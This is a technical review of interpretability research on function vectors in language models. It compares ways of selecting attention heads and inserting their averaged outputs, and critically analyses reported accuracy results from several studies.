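Ranking heads by AIE keeps only those that help on average, whereas Wang studied helpful and harmful heads together, calling them writers and cancellers. This report uses the terms supporting heads and suppressing heads.

The three Pythia models have 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt shows four labelled pairs of digits from 0 to 7 and then a fifth pair for the model to label A or B. In the task Wang calls hierarchical, the rule is a comparison, such as "A if the digits add up to more than 7". In the task Wang calls modular, the rule depends on whether the sum is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7.

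Wang selected the heads in two steps. The first used direct logit attribution. A model obtains the logit of a token by multiplying the final state of the residual stream with a vector that belongs to that token. Since the final state is a sum, the logit splits into one term for each component that wrote to the stream. For head $h$, the direct contribution to the right label is

$$\text{DLA}_h(x) = a_h(x) \cdot (u_{\text{right}} - u_{\text{wrong}})$$

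where $u_{\text{right}}$ and $u_{\text{wrong}}$ are the output vectors for the two labels. A positive value means that the head's output favours the right label, and a negative value that it favours the wrong one. The measure ignores anything the head achieves by influencing later layers.

To isolate the part that depends on the example labels, Wang subtracted the average attribution on prompts with permuted labels and kept the heads for which the remainder was statistically significant. The shortlist also included the 20 to 27 heads with the largest raw attributions, whether or not these depended on the labels. Each shortlist had only 20 to 30 heads, so at least two thirds of them would have qualified on raw attribution alone.

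The second step tested the shortlisted heads causally. Wang made pairs of prompts with the same query but different rules in the examples, transferred one head's direct contribution between them, and measured how much of the difference in the model's preference this reproduced. A head counted as supporting if it moved the preference at least 5% of the way towards the outcome on the intact prompt, and as suppressing if it moved the preference at least 5% the other way. The effect also had to be statistically significant. This left 11 to 15 heads for each combination of model and task.

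Wang then removed whole groups of heads on 500 new prompts. The table shows how much setting the heads' outputs to zero changed the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one.

| Task and model | Supporting / suppressing heads | Supporting removed | Suppressing removed | Both removed | Accuracy before and after removing suppressing heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
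| Comparison, 410M | 8 / 6 | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 | 54.6% → 61.4% |
| Comparison, 1B | 9 / 4 | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.43 | 57.6% → 60.0% |
| Comparison, 1.4B | 10 / 4 | −0.32 | +0.15 | −0.13 | 60.8% → 65.4% |
| Divisibility, 410M | 8 / 3 | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.14 | 55.6% → 59.0% |
| Divisibility, 1B | 8 / 6 | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 | 54.6% → 58.2% |
| Divisibility, 1.4B | 11 / 4 | −0.49 | +0.13 | −0.38 | 56.2% → 59.8% |

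The signs agree in all six cases. A shift of +0.29 increases the odds of the right label by about a third. In the smallest model, the two groups' effects cancel almost exactly on comparison rules, so a researcher who removed all 14 heads together and looked only at the average preference would conclude that the heads did nothing.

That cancellation depends on the removal method. When Wang replaced both groups' outputs with their task averages instead of zeros, the same model's preference for the right label fell by 0.17. Setting an output to zero also deletes whatever the head adds on every prompt, and this constant part seems to have contributed to the cancellation.

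The suppression comes from the content of the examples, at least in the strongest cases. Suppressing heads attend less to the example labels than supporting heads do, and more to the formatting commas and spaces. Yet for 20 of the 27 suppressing heads (counting a head once for each task), most of the negative attribution came from the digits and labels. In the smallest model, almost all of head 11-4's negative attribution came from the example labels. When Wang kept the head's attention weights fixed but shuffled the vectors $v_i$ between positions, 82% of the negative contribution disappeared on comparison rules and 52% on divisibility rules.

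In the smallest model, a group of six heads suppresses the right answer on comparison rules and capital cities but supports it on antonyms. The three heads that suppress the right answer on the divisibility task are all among these six, but removing only those three barely affected antonyms. The support must come mainly from the other three heads or from an interaction among all six. The antonym result calls for some caution because the test used a different prompt format and measured only the logit of the right answer. Removing a group might lower the logits of wrong answers too.

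The gains in accuracy are harder to interpret than the shifts in preference, because the models did so poorly on the tasks. If Wang drew the digits and the rules uniformly, a model that always gave the more common label would be right about 61% of the time on comparison rules and 71% on divisibility rules. None of the three models reached that level before the intervention. Removing heads could therefore raise accuracy by making the more common label more likely, even if the model followed the rule no better.

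One of Wang's results supports this. Replacing the outputs of both groups of heads with their averages raised accuracy in all six cases, and by 8.2 to 12.8 points on divisibility rules. An average contains nothing about the examples in the current prompt, so the improvement can't have come from those heads using the examples better. This problem affects the assignment of heads to the two groups less, because a constant preference for one label cancels out when two prompts differ only in their rule.

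It is also unclear how many of these heads would count as function vector heads in the original sense. Direct attribution finds heads whose output pushes directly towards or away from an answer, while the AIE also includes the effects of that output through later layers. A head that passes information about the task to later layers could therefore have a high AIE and almost no direct attribution. Wang acknowledges that the overlap between the two selections has not yet been measured under matched conditions. The opposition between supporting and suppressing heads was found in heads that respond to examples in small models, and it may not apply to the ten heads in GPT-J.

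## Building the vector and inserting it into a prompt without examples

After the search, building a function vector takes nothing more than addition. Todd and colleagues already have the average output of every head over 100 few-shot prompts for each task, since the search relies on those averages. They take the heads with the highest AIE, call this set $\mathcal{A}$, and add up the averages:

$$v_t = \sum_{(\ell, j)\,\in\,\mathcal{A}} \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

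The result, $v_t$, is the function vector for task $t$. In GPT-J it has 4,096 numbers, like every vector in that model's residual stream. Each model's function vectors all come from the same set of heads, so the antonym vector and the French translation vector differ only because the same ten heads produce different outputs on antonym prompts than on translation prompts.

The sum gives every selected head the same weight, regardless of its AIE. Each head's contribution to the total depends on the length of its average output, which the AIE does not measure directly.

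### Adding across layers and inserting at one

The ten heads lie in several layers, and one of them, 24-6, is fifteen layers above layer 9, where the vector is normally added. The heads' outputs can be added together because they share a residual stream, but it is less obvious that the model can use an output from layer 24 at layer 9. The evidence from swapping adjacent layers covers only short moves. Todd and colleagues also tried adding each head's average output at its own layer. In GPT-J this worked about as well on most tasks, so moving the outputs to a different layer seems to do little harm overall.

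To insert the vector, they add it to the residual stream at the last token, after a chosen injection layer $\ell$:

$$h_\ell(p) := h_\ell(p) + v_t$$

All earlier positions keep their values, and the later layers run normally. This has the same effect as giving layer 9 of GPT-J a seventeenth attention head that outputs $v_t$ for every prompt.

The search replaced a head's output, whereas insertion adds the vector and leaves the heads' outputs in place. On a shuffled-label prompt, the ten heads still produce their outputs for the scrambled examples, and the vector has to outweigh them. Any improvement must therefore come from adding the vector, while an improvement measured by the CIE could also come from removing the head's original output. The drawback is that insertion adds a second copy of any part of a head's output that is the same on every prompt. During the search that part cancelled,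 because substitution removed it and put it back.

Todd and colleagues insert the vector at about a third of the model's depth (layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J and layer 26 of 80 in the largest Llama 2). They chose this depth because it worked well in practice, and accuracy drops sharply when they insert the vector in late layers. They add the vector without scaling it. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* builds a separate vector from each prompt, without averaging, and multiplies it by a factor $\alpha$, searching over both the layer and the factor. Accuracy figures from the two studies are hard to compare because Todd and colleagues use a fixed layer and scale, while the other study tunes both.

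### The antonym task from start to finish

The antonym vector is the sum of the ten heads' average outputs at the final colon of intact antonym prompts. The test prompt is just "Q: early A:", with no examples. GPT-J processes it as usual up to layer 9, where the state at the final colon contains little to suggest that the answer should be an opposite. The researchers add the antonym vector to that state and let the remaining layers run. They count the answer as correct if "late" is the most likely next token.

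The averaged vector supplies the task but contains little about the query word, "late". That word is still in the prompt, and attention heads in later layers can bring information about it to the colon.

Sample outputs from GPT-J suggest that a function vector's effect depends on its content, and not just on disturbing the model enough to dislodge a default response. Given only "Q: Sunday A:", the model repeats "Sunday". Adding a function vector for the next item in a sequence changes the answer to "Monday", and adding one for the previous item changes it to "Saturday". The prompt, the injection layer and the ten heads are the same in both cases, so the difference between the answers must come from the content of the vectors.

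### The number of heads

Ten heads are enough in GPT-J because, as the previous section described, gains in zero-shot accuracy begin to level off around there on most tasks. For larger models, Todd and colleagues increased the number roughly in proportion to the total:

| Model | Heads in the vector | Heads in the model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 10 | 448 | 2.2% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 20 | 1,024 | 2.0% |
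| Llama 2, 13 billion | 50 | 1,600 | 3.1% |
| GPT-NeoX, 20 billion | 50 | 2,816 | 1.8% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 100 | 5,120 | 2.0% |

The larger counts are extrapolations from GPT-J. There is no strong reason to expect a model with ten times as many heads to use ten times as many of them to carry a task.

Including too many heads can also reduce accuracy. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) applies the method to a model that answers questions about how things in an image relate to each other. Zero-shot accuracy rises quickly with the first few heads, peaks at 6 to 12, and gradually declines as the researchers add more, up to 50. They attribute the decline to the extra heads being less informative. The decline may also occur because each extra head increases the vector's magnitude, so the vector disturbs the state at the last token more strongly.

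Todd and colleagues chose the number of heads by looking at zero-shot accuracy on 18 tasks, including the six in their main test. This gives the vector an advantage in that test, but it can't be large because accuracy barely changes with the number of heads around ten.

### The main test

The six tasks are giving a word's antonym, capitalising a word, naming a country's capital, translating from English to French, putting a verb into the past tense and making a noun plural. Todd and colleagues ran each test with five random seeds and used only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten examples. An answer counts as correct if the most likely next token matches the first token of the expected answer.

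| Model | Added at the last token | Zero-shot accuracy | Shuffled-label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Nothing | 5.5% | 39.1% |
| GPT-J | Layer average | 9.5% | 79.5% |
| GPT-J | Function vector | 57.5% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | Nothing | 6.7% | 32.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | Function vector | 57.1% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | Nothing | 8.2% | 52.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | Function vector | 83.8% | 96.5% |

The standard deviations over the five seeds are between 0.1 and 3.1 percentage points, so chance variation between runs can't account for the improvements.

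Because of the filter on queries, each model's accuracy with ten correct examples is 100% on this test, so one can read a score as the share of the model's few-shot ability that the intervention recovers. In GPT-J, the vector adds about 52 points in both settings. This closes 55% of the gap to few-shot performance on zero-shot prompts and 85% on shuffled-label prompts, where the gap is smaller because the model starts at 39.1%. In Llama 2 70B, the vector closes 82% of the gap on zero-shot prompts and 93% on shuffled-label prompts.

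With the function vector inserted, GPT-J still does substantially worse on zero-shot prompts than on few-shot prompts. Few-shot prompts must therefore provide something useful that the ten averaged head outputs don't. Part of it is probably the format, which scrambled examples still provide.

Filtering could make the method look better than it is. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 queries with ten examples, and the vector recovers 40 of those 80. The filtered score is 50%, while the score over all queries could be as low as 40%. Todd and colleagues repeated the zero-shot test in GPT-J without the filter and got very similar results, with slight drops on a few tasks.

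#### The comparison with the layer average

The full state at the last token can carry substantial usable information about the task, even though the layer average scored only 9.5% on zero-shot prompts. Using full states in GPT-J and six other models, Hendel and colleagues kept about 80 to 90% of few-shot accuracy, against 10 to 20% for the models without examples.

Hendel and colleagues took the state from a single few-shot prompt with a dummy query and used it to replace the state at the last token of the new prompt. They picked the best layer for each model on separate data. Todd and colleagues instead added one full state to another, which doubles whatever the two states share, including the large common offset that Jorgensen and colleagues identified. Replacing the state avoids this and loses little important information, because the query word remains available at its own position.

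The table shows that adding the sum of the ten heads' averages at layer 9 works much better than adding the average full state there. This supports the selection of heads, since the ten averages are only a small part of what the model has computed at the last token. It is weaker evidence about where the task is represented, because some of the difference comes from how the researchers used the full state.

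#### Results by task

The average also conceals large differences between tasks. In a separate set of zero-shot results for GPT-J, the vector reaches these accuracies:

| Task | Zero-shot accuracy with the function vector |
|---|---|
| Country to capital | 83.2% |
| Capitalise | 70.5% |
| Antonym | 48.2% |
| Singular to plural | 47.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% |
| Present to past | 19.7% |

These average 52.2%, less than the 57.5% in the main test, so the two sets of figures probably come from different runs. Difficulty doesn't easily explain the ranking, because forming a past tense is no harder for a language model than naming the capital of Mongolia, and the test includes only verbs that GPT-J gets right when given examples.

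Todd and colleagues also tested 34 other tasks. With the vector inserted, GPT-J scored 46.1% on zero-shot prompts and 80.4% on shuffled-label prompts, and Llama 2 70B scored 74.2% and 93.0%. These scores are lower than on the six main tasks, by about 10 to 11 points for GPT-J and 3.5 to 10 for Llama 2 70B, but the method clearly works on more than a handful of favourable cases.

Judging by the results by task, GPT-J's 34 tasks consist of 12 additional abstractive tasks and 22 that are mostly extractive, such as picking the first item from a list. The extractive tasks were not used to choose the heads, but they are easier to get right by accident. A model that repeats one word from a three-word list will be correct about a third of the time. The averages for the 34 tasks have no matching baseline, so they are harder to interpret than the main results, although GPT-J picks the correct item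 much more often with the vector than without it.

### Ordinary sentences

The test prompts so far have used the same "Q:" and "A:" labels as the prompts that produced the vector. The vector also works when the researchers change these labels and separators, though the results vary more. In a more demanding test, Todd and colleagues dropped the question-and-answer form. They wrote the beginning of an ordinary sentence containing a query word and let GPT-J continue it. They added the vector at layer 9 to the last token of the prompt and then to every token the model generated. They counted a continuation as correct if the expected word appeared within five tokens.

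| Beginning of the text, with the query word as x | GPT-J | GPT-J with the antonym vector |
|---|---|---|
| The word "x", means | 1.5% | 55.2% |
| When I think of the word "x", it usually means | 0.3% | 67.7% |
| When I think of x, I usually | 0.0% | 61.1% |
| Two sentences about looking up "x" in a dictionary | 2.7% | 46.0% |
| The word x can be understood as a synonym for | 2.4% | 52.7% |

For example, GPT-J continues the dictionary text about the word "marriage" with "a legal union between a man and". With the antonym vector inserted, it continues with "divorce". The last row of the table is the most surprising, because the vector overrides a sentence that explicitly requires a synonym. The model writes that "erroneous" can be understood as a synonym for "correct".

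The vector produces similar gains on the other five tasks. Depending on the sentence, accuracy with the vector ranges from 76% to 98% for capitalising, from 36% to 83% for plurals, from 16% to 67% for past tenses and from 19% to 51% for French. It ranges from 57% to 72% for capital cities, for which the researchers used three other sentences and allowed ten tokens. Without the vector, GPT-J stays below 1% on plurals, past tenses and French. It does better on capital cities, reaching 23% when the text recommends a place to visit in a country, since a capital is a natural way to complete that sentence.

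On past tenses, the vector gets 19.7% in the question-and-answer format but about 50% or more on four of the five sentences. This suggests that the low score comes from how the vector interacts with a bare "Q:" and "A:" rather than from a lack of information about the task. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the expected word can appear anywhere in five tokens in the sentences, while the zero-shot test counts only the first token.

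The five-token limit probably also explains why "When I think of x, I usually" does worst on four of the five tasks that share these sentences. The grammar calls for a verb next, and the model often writes "think of" before giving an answer, which uses two of the five tokens.

With the French vector, GPT-J sometimes continues in French after translating the word, as when it is asked for a synonym of "link" and answers "lien". Todd and colleagues take this as a sign that the vector captures more than the one-word translation task it came from. They may be right, but they add the vector again at every generated token, which pushes each new word towards French. Inserting the vector only once would show whether the model continues in French without that repeated influence.

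They also suggest that the task representation in few-shot prompts resembles one that the model uses when it predicts ordinary text. The results fit this idea, because later layers respond to the vector similarly in both settings, but they don't establish that GPT-J produces anything like an antonym vector when it reads ordinary text, such as a sentence that contrasts two words. Testing that would require looking for such a vector in the model's activations on such text.

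### Tasks on which the vector does little

Todd and colleagues name four tasks on which the function vector has little effect in GPT-J's zero-shot test:

- giving a synonym
- labelling a film review as positive or negative
- naming the sport that an athlete plays
- changing the first letter of a word to lower case

GPT-J can do all four tasks to some extent when given examples, since the researchers would otherwise have left them out. The information it needs must therefore reach the last token. Either the ten heads don't carry enough of that information, or adding their average outputs doesn't provide it in a form the model can use.

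The choice of heads may partly explain the result on film reviews. Tasks that the model can guess from shuffled labels contribute little to the average indirect effect (AIE), so heads that matter mainly for those tasks could easily fall below the cut-off. The same could apply to the sports task if a few popular sports make up most of the answers.

This explanation doesn't work for lower-casing, where shuffled answers give almost no information about what to do with the query. The lower-casing vector's failure is especially odd because the vector for capitalising, the reverse task on the same list of words, reaches 70.5%. One guess is that GPT-J generally tends to begin answers with a capital letter, which would help the capitalising vector and hinder the lower-casing one.

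The scoring may explain the poor result on synonyms. The data set accepts only one answer for each word, such as "fiery" for "spirited", although "lively" would do as well. This doesn't lower the few-shot scores, because the filter on queries keeps only words for which the model gave the accepted answer from a few-shot prompt. With the vector, the model may choose another good synonym, and the test would count that as wrong.

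### What the scoring hides

The scoring rule in the main test can be too strict or too lenient. It is too strict when the vector makes the right answer much more likely but another token still comes first. Todd and colleagues looked at which tokens gain the most probability when they add a vector. With the French vector and the query "wolf", GPT-J gives a wrong answer, but the token that gains the most is "lou", the beginning of the correct "loup". Its log-probability rises by 6.3, which makes it more than 500 times as likely if the logarithms are natural, as is usual. For "advertisement", the expected answer in the data set is "publicité", and the vector strongly promotes "pub". It promotes "ann", the beginning of "annonce", even more, but "annonce" would count as wrong although it is also a valid translation.

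A token that starts with a probability of one in a million and becomes 500 times as likely still has a probability of only 0.05%. Such increases show that the vector makes the correct answer more likely even on queries that it fails, but they can't be added to its accuracy.

The rule is too lenient when different answers begin with the same token. San José and San Salvador, the capitals of Costa Rica and El Salvador, probably both start with "San", so a model that gave one in place of the other would still be scored as correct. The antonym task doesn't have this problem, because Todd and colleagues kept only pairs in which each word is a single token.

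A correct first choice also may not show which function the vector performs. For South Africa, the tokens that gain the most from the capital-city vector are the beginnings of Pretoria, Johannesburg, Durban, Cape Town and Kimberley. For Syria, the list includes Damascus, Tartus, Raqqa and Aleppo. All of these are cities in the right country, but most are not capitals. A vector that made the model name any city in the country could produce much the same pattern, and it would still score well whenever the capital is the city the model is most likely to name. The capital gains the most in both cases, which is some evidence for the narrower function of naming the capital.

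A forum post, *The imposters among us: function vectors that ace every check*, describes a clear case of a vector performing the wrong function. It tests Llama-3.2-3B on moving a month forward by a fixed number $k$, so with $k = 3$ the answer to "February" is "May". The post uses Todd and colleagues' method to build twelve vectors, one for each $k$ from 0 to 11, from few-shot prompts that contain only the months from September to December. Inserting these vectors raised average zero-shot accuracy from 8% to 26%.

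About 95% of the answers were a month next to the one in the query, whatever the value of $k$. This raised the average enough to count as a modest success by the usual standard, because a neighbouring month is correct, or nearly so, for a few of the shifts. A set of vectors that worked only for shifts of 0, 1 and 11 would score 25%.

To detect this, the authors take the share of answers that fit the intended function and subtract the share that fit a rival function, using only shifts on which the two disagree. The score is +1 if the vector always performs the intended task and −1 if it always performs the rival. The September-to-December vectors scored −0.94. Vectors from prompts with all twelve months scored +0.35, so even these often gave something other than the intended month.

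The post covers one small model and one family of tasks, and months are unusual because a simple wrong rule sometimes gives the right answer. Such coincidences are less likely in Todd and colleagues' six tasks. No obvious alternative function turns "early" into "late" and also gets half of all other antonyms right. Coincidences are more likely in the capital cities task, because a country's capital is often its best-known city. Testing countries where it is not, such as Australia and Turkey, would help to distinguish a function that returns the capital from one that returns the best-known city.

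## Other ways to choose the heads and insert their outputs

Todd and colleagues rank heads by AIE and add the selected heads' outputs to the residual stream at a single layer. Later researchers varied these two choices separately, and their results give some idea of how much a function vector's success depends on using those heads and inserting their outputs that way.

Pham, Segeler and colleagues (2026), in *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors*, tested an alternative to each choice in the instruction-tuned models Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B. They built their vectors from written instructions instead of examples, with prompts such as "Find the antonym. Q: old A:". An instruction has no labels to shuffle, so to compute the AIE they replaced it with unrelated tokens to which the model assigns about the same probability. They kept the top 20 heads from each ranking and tested the vectors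 on 47 tasks, with only the query in the prompt.

### Ranking heads by relevance

One alternative to the AIE is layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the logit of the right answer and works backwards, dividing that number among the quantities that produced it. *The Atlas of In-Context Learning* (Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues, 2025) used it to find heads that matter when a model answers questions from a supplied text.

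The model first processes an intact prompt in the normal way. A single backward pass then divides up the answer's logit. Where several terms add up, each receives the part it contributed. Where two quantities are multiplied, each receives half. This happens inside every attention head, which multiplies the vector it takes from a position by the attention weight it gives that position. For one head at the last token, the relevance of the weight on position $i$ is

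$$R_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\, w_i\, (v_i \cdot g)$$

where $w_i$ is the attention weight, $v_i$ is the short vector that the head takes from position $i$, and $g$ is an adjusted gradient: it describes how the answer's logit responds to changes in the head's weighted sum.

The gradient needs adjusting because of steps such as normalisation, which rescales the stream before a layer uses it. Doubling the stream before normalisation does not change the result, so multiplying each component by its ordinary gradient through that step and adding up the products gives zero, however much the components contributed. Relevance propagation avoids this by treating the rescaling factor as a constant.

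To turn these values into a ranking, Pham and colleagues marked the words in each instruction that define the task. They did this by hand, deleting words until any further deletion would leave the task undefined. In "Predict the country of the capital city", for example, "country" is such a word. A head's score is the sum of its positive relevance over the set $J$ of marked positions:

$$\rho = \sum_{i \in J} \max(R_i, 0)$$

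Suppose a head gives "country" a weight of 0.4 and the full stop 0.5, and the products $v_i \cdot g$ are 2 and 0.1 (all invented numbers). The relevance is 0.4 for the weight on "country" and 0.025 for the weight on the full stop. The head attends more to the full stop, but what it takes from "country" contributes far more to the answer. Only "country" counts towards the score, so a head that reads the task from the full stop, after an earlier head has moved it there, would score nothing for doing so.

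#### Accuracy and speed

Ranking heads by relevance gave higher average accuracy than ranking them by AIE in all three models, by up to 19.4 percentage points. The two rankings selected mostly different heads, sometimes at different depths, but the heads they shared were all in middle layers.

This advantage appears when the same 20 heads are used for every task. With these shared sets, only the heads ranked by relevance gave useful results on tasks that involve capitalising or translating. When Pham and colleagues selected a separate set for each task, ranking by indirect effect did about as well as ranking by relevance.

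They suggest that relevance propagation works better because it accounts for interactions between components, while patching tests each head in isolation. The results with separate sets count against this, because patching tests heads in isolation there too. More likely, tasks have little influence on a shared AIE ranking when no single head changes the probability much. Relevance propagation divides up the logit of an answer the model already gets right, which may give these tasks more weight.

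The difference in speed is clearer. Computing the AIE takes a forward pass for every head on every prompt, while relevance takes one forward and one backward pass for all heads together. On the same graphics card, AIE processed between 1.6 and 4.6 prompts a minute and relevance between 1,168 and 1,542. Relevance was 337 to 803 times faster, with an average of about 500. These timings don't include marking the task-defining words. Pham and colleagues also had to drop three tasks, such as picking the alphabetically first word in a list, because they could not identify suitable words.

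Most of this speed is available without giving up the AIE. A head's indirect effect on a corrupted prompt $\tilde{p}$ is approximately

$$\text{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde{p}) \approx \nabla_{a_{\ell j}} f(\tilde{p})[y] \cdot \big(\bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j} - a_{\ell j}(\tilde{p})\big)$$

which is the ordinary gradient of the answer's probability multiplied by the change that the patch would make. One backward pass gives this estimate for every head. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* checks it against full patching in Llama 3.1 70B, on a task of completing abstract patterns. The two methods agreed on 19 of the top 20 heads and 90% of the top 50. They agreed less well on the order of all the heads, with a rank correlation of 0.60, but most heads have effects near zero and their order matters little.

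Using gradients therefore doesn't have to change which heads rank highest. Relevance ranking probably finds different heads than the AIE because it measures how much of the answer on an intact prompt passes from the task-defining words through a given head. One could check this with the method from *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), which keeps the comparison between two prompts but replaces the ordinary gradients with relevance coefficients. If it selected the same heads as the AIE on these tasks, the adjusted gradients could not explain the difference.

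### Returning each head's output to its own layer

Pham and colleagues also changed where the outputs go. In distributed insertion, each head's average output goes back in where it came from. Todd and colleagues had tried a version of this in GPT-J, adding to the stream after each layer $k$ only the averages of the selected heads in that layer:

$$h_k \;\rightarrow\; h_k + \sum_{(\ell, j)\,\in\,\mathcal{A},\; \ell = k} \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

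The heads' contributions sum to the ordinary function vector, but each is added at its own head's layer. The layers between two selected heads can therefore process the earlier contribution before the later one is added. This method also doesn't require choosing an injection layer.

In GPT-J, distributed and single-layer insertion worked equally well on all six main tasks when the prompts had shuffled labels. On zero-shot prompts, distributed insertion was worse for translating into French, better for forming past tenses (the task on which the single-layer vector did worst), and about equal on the other four.

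Pham and colleagues found that distributed insertion was more accurate in all three models and with both rankings, by up to 15.6 points. They had searched for the best injection layer in each model, so a badly chosen layer does not explain the difference.

The two studies differ in several ways. Pham and colleagues used newer, instruction-tuned models, prompts with instructions instead of examples, and twice as many heads as the GPT-J vector contains. The instructions are probably not the main cause of the gap, because *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) found a similar one with few-shot prompts. In Gemma-2 with 2 billion parameters, average accuracy was 57.0% when they inserted each head's vector separately and 44.2% when they added the sum of the vectors at one layer.

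The distance between a head's own layer and the injection layer is probably not the main reason for the loss from summing in Gemma-2. Distance could also matter, because the residual stream usually grows in magnitude with depth, so an output from a late layer may be too large for an early one. But the loss was almost the same for a group of heads in layers 12 to 15 (12.5 points) and a group mostly in layers 6 to 9 (13.0 points). If distance were the main reason, the two losses should have differed more.

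That leaves differences between the models, and perhaps the strength of the insertion. Adler and colleagues multiplied each head's vector by 10 when they inserted the vectors separately in Gemma-2, whereas Todd and colleagues added the averages without scaling them. Running both kinds of insertion in GPT-J and a newer model, with the same prompts and a range of strengths, would help settle the question.

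#### What the combined method gets wrong

When Pham and colleagues combined relevance-ranked heads with distributed insertion, the model made 41 errors on the antonym task. In 23 of these, the expected word ranked second in the model's output. They classed 17 of the errors as synonyms of the expected answer, such as "bad" instead of "evil" for "goodness". Another nine were the beginnings of possible antonyms, such as "imp" for "polite", which could continue as "impolite". That left 15 real failures, including three in which the model repeated the query. Counting the other 26 as correct would bring accuracy to 96%, which is somewhat generous because the model might not have completed "imp" as "impolite".

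Another example is translation into Spanish, with a prompt that contains the sentence "I love Yellowstone National Park." With the standard function vector, the model's output is in English. With the combined method, the output is "Me too!" followed by a question in Spanish about whether the reader likes Yellowstone. The vector pushes the model towards Spanish, but the model does not translate the sentence.

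### Ranking heads by their departure from ordinary text

Adler and colleagues choose heads whose outputs are unusual on task prompts. They estimate what each head would add at a colon in ordinary text, then measure how far its average output on few-shot prompts differs from that estimate.

The estimate is called a mean field, a term from physics for replacing many individual interactions with their average. Let $P_k$ be the average attention that a head gives, from a colon, to tokens of type $k$ (all occurrences of "the", for instance), and let $o_k$ be what it would add if it attended only to a typical token of that type. The expected output and the departure from it are

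$$\hat{a}_{\ell j} = \sum_k P_k\, o_k, \qquad r^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j} - \hat{a}_{\ell j}$$

and the heads with the longest vectors $r^{\,t}_{\ell j}$ rank highest. For GPT-J, they used a simpler estimate of the expected output, the head's average output at 241 colons in ordinary text.

Once the expected outputs are available, this ranking takes one forward pass per prompt and doesn't need corrupted prompts or the right answer to the query. But a head can depart from its usual behaviour for reasons unrelated to the task. For example, ordinary text rarely consists of a list of word pairs, so a head that responds to the list format might also rank high.

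The departure $r^{\,t}_{\ell j}$ can also replace the plain average in the function vector. Adler and colleagues ranked heads by AIE and by the mean-field method, and tested each ranking with and without the expected output subtracted from the inserted vector. They chose ten heads per task under each ranking and scored each of the four combinations on 120 zero-shot queries per task. The table gives the accuracies in Gemma-2 with the sum added at one layer.

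| Task | Heads shared by the two rankings | AIE heads, plain average | AIE heads, expected output subtracted | Mean-field heads, plain average | Mean-field heads, expected output subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 2 of 10 | 57% | 82% | 79% | 76% |
| Country to capital | 2–3 | 91% | 91% | 1% | 1% |
| Present to past | 3 | 47% | 87% | 96% | 93% |
| Country to language | 2 | 27% | 40% | 40% | 37% |
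| Country to currency | 2–3 | 7% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| English to French | 2 | 0% | 10% | 38% | 26% |

Neither ranking is better on every task. The mean-field heads do well on past tenses and French, where the AIE heads with plain averages do much worse, but fail on capitals and currencies. Inserting each head's vector separately raises the mean-field heads' accuracy to 71% on French and about 20% on capitals, but their accuracy on currencies stays at zero.

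Subtracting the expected output from the inserted vector raises accuracy for the AIE heads on most tasks, by 20 points on average. This makes sense because the subtraction removes much of the constant output that plain insertion would duplicate. The subtraction slightly lowers accuracy for the mean-field heads.

Adler and colleagues also checked whether the subtraction matters for choosing the heads. When they ranked the Gemma-2 heads by the length of the plain average instead, five or six of the ten selected heads stayed the same, but accuracy on capitals fell to zero at every insertion strength. They conclude that ranking without the subtraction selects heads whose outputs are large for reasons unrelated to the task. That is plausible, but capitals are a poor test because the mean-field heads do badly on this task even with the subtraction.

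The two approaches agree much more in GPT-J. The mean-field ranking selects seven of Todd and colleagues' ten heads on antonyms, five on capitals and four on past tenses. Even an AIE ranking recomputed on each task alone recovers only seven or eight of those ten, so seven is about as much overlap as one could expect. Accuracy is also nearly equal. With plain averages inserted, the original ten heads score 86%, 76% and 100% on the three tasks, and the mean-field heads score 84%, 76% and 97%. Ten random heads score at most 1%.

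The method has a different effect in the smallest GPT-2. When the vector for capitals was inserted, the model named a capital city on all 120 queries, but almost never the right one. Here the vector carried information about the kind of answer, but not about the relation between a country and its capital. With examples in the prompt, the same model gets 54% of capitals right, so it can use that relation to some extent.

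### Different heads, same task

In GPT-J, two partly different sets of heads give almost the same accuracy on three tasks, while random heads don't work. In Gemma-2, two sets that share only two heads can both make the model produce antonyms. A head can therefore be useful in a function vector without having a high AIE, and the ten heads in GPT-J are one of several workable selections. Not every plausible selection works, though, as the results for capitals in Gemma-2 show.

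One possible explanation is redundancy, with several heads adding similar information about the task to the residual stream. Another is that the mean-field heads supply information that the AIE heads pass on, as the mean-field heads in Gemma-2 lie mostly in layers 6 to 9 and the AIE heads in layers 12 to 15. Inserting either group's output could then start the same process at a different stage. One could test this by inserting the mean-field heads' outputs while holding the AIE heads at their normal zero-shot outputs. If the model no longer performed the task, that would show that the effect depends on the AIE heads.

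*Causality ≠ Invariance* ranks heads by how consistently their outputs represent a concept, such as "antonym", across languages and question formats. The highest-ranked heads lie in much the same layers as the heads with high AIE. But the top 20 of the two rankings share almost no heads, so similar depth is not evidence that two rankings select the same ones.

Insertion tests whether a set of heads is sufficient to trigger a task, and several sets can pass even if the model normally relies on only one. Removing heads can help show which set the model relies on. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* does this in 17 models on the pattern-completion task. Removing the 12.5% of heads with the highest AIE, which was mostly estimated from gradients, lowered accuracy by 43 points more than removing random heads did. For heads ranked by how consistently they represent the pattern, the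 largest such difference was 21 points, and reaching it required removing more heads. The models thus depended more on the heads with high AIE.

Relevance can also find heads that a model depends on. In Llama 3.1 8B, Kahardipraja and colleagues used it to select heads involved in answering questions from a supplied text or from memory. Removing 20 of them lowered the share of correct answers by 14% to 64%, depending on the setting, while removing random heads had almost no effect. But they selected those heads for question answering, so the result doesn't show how much a model relies on the heads that Pham and colleagues found.

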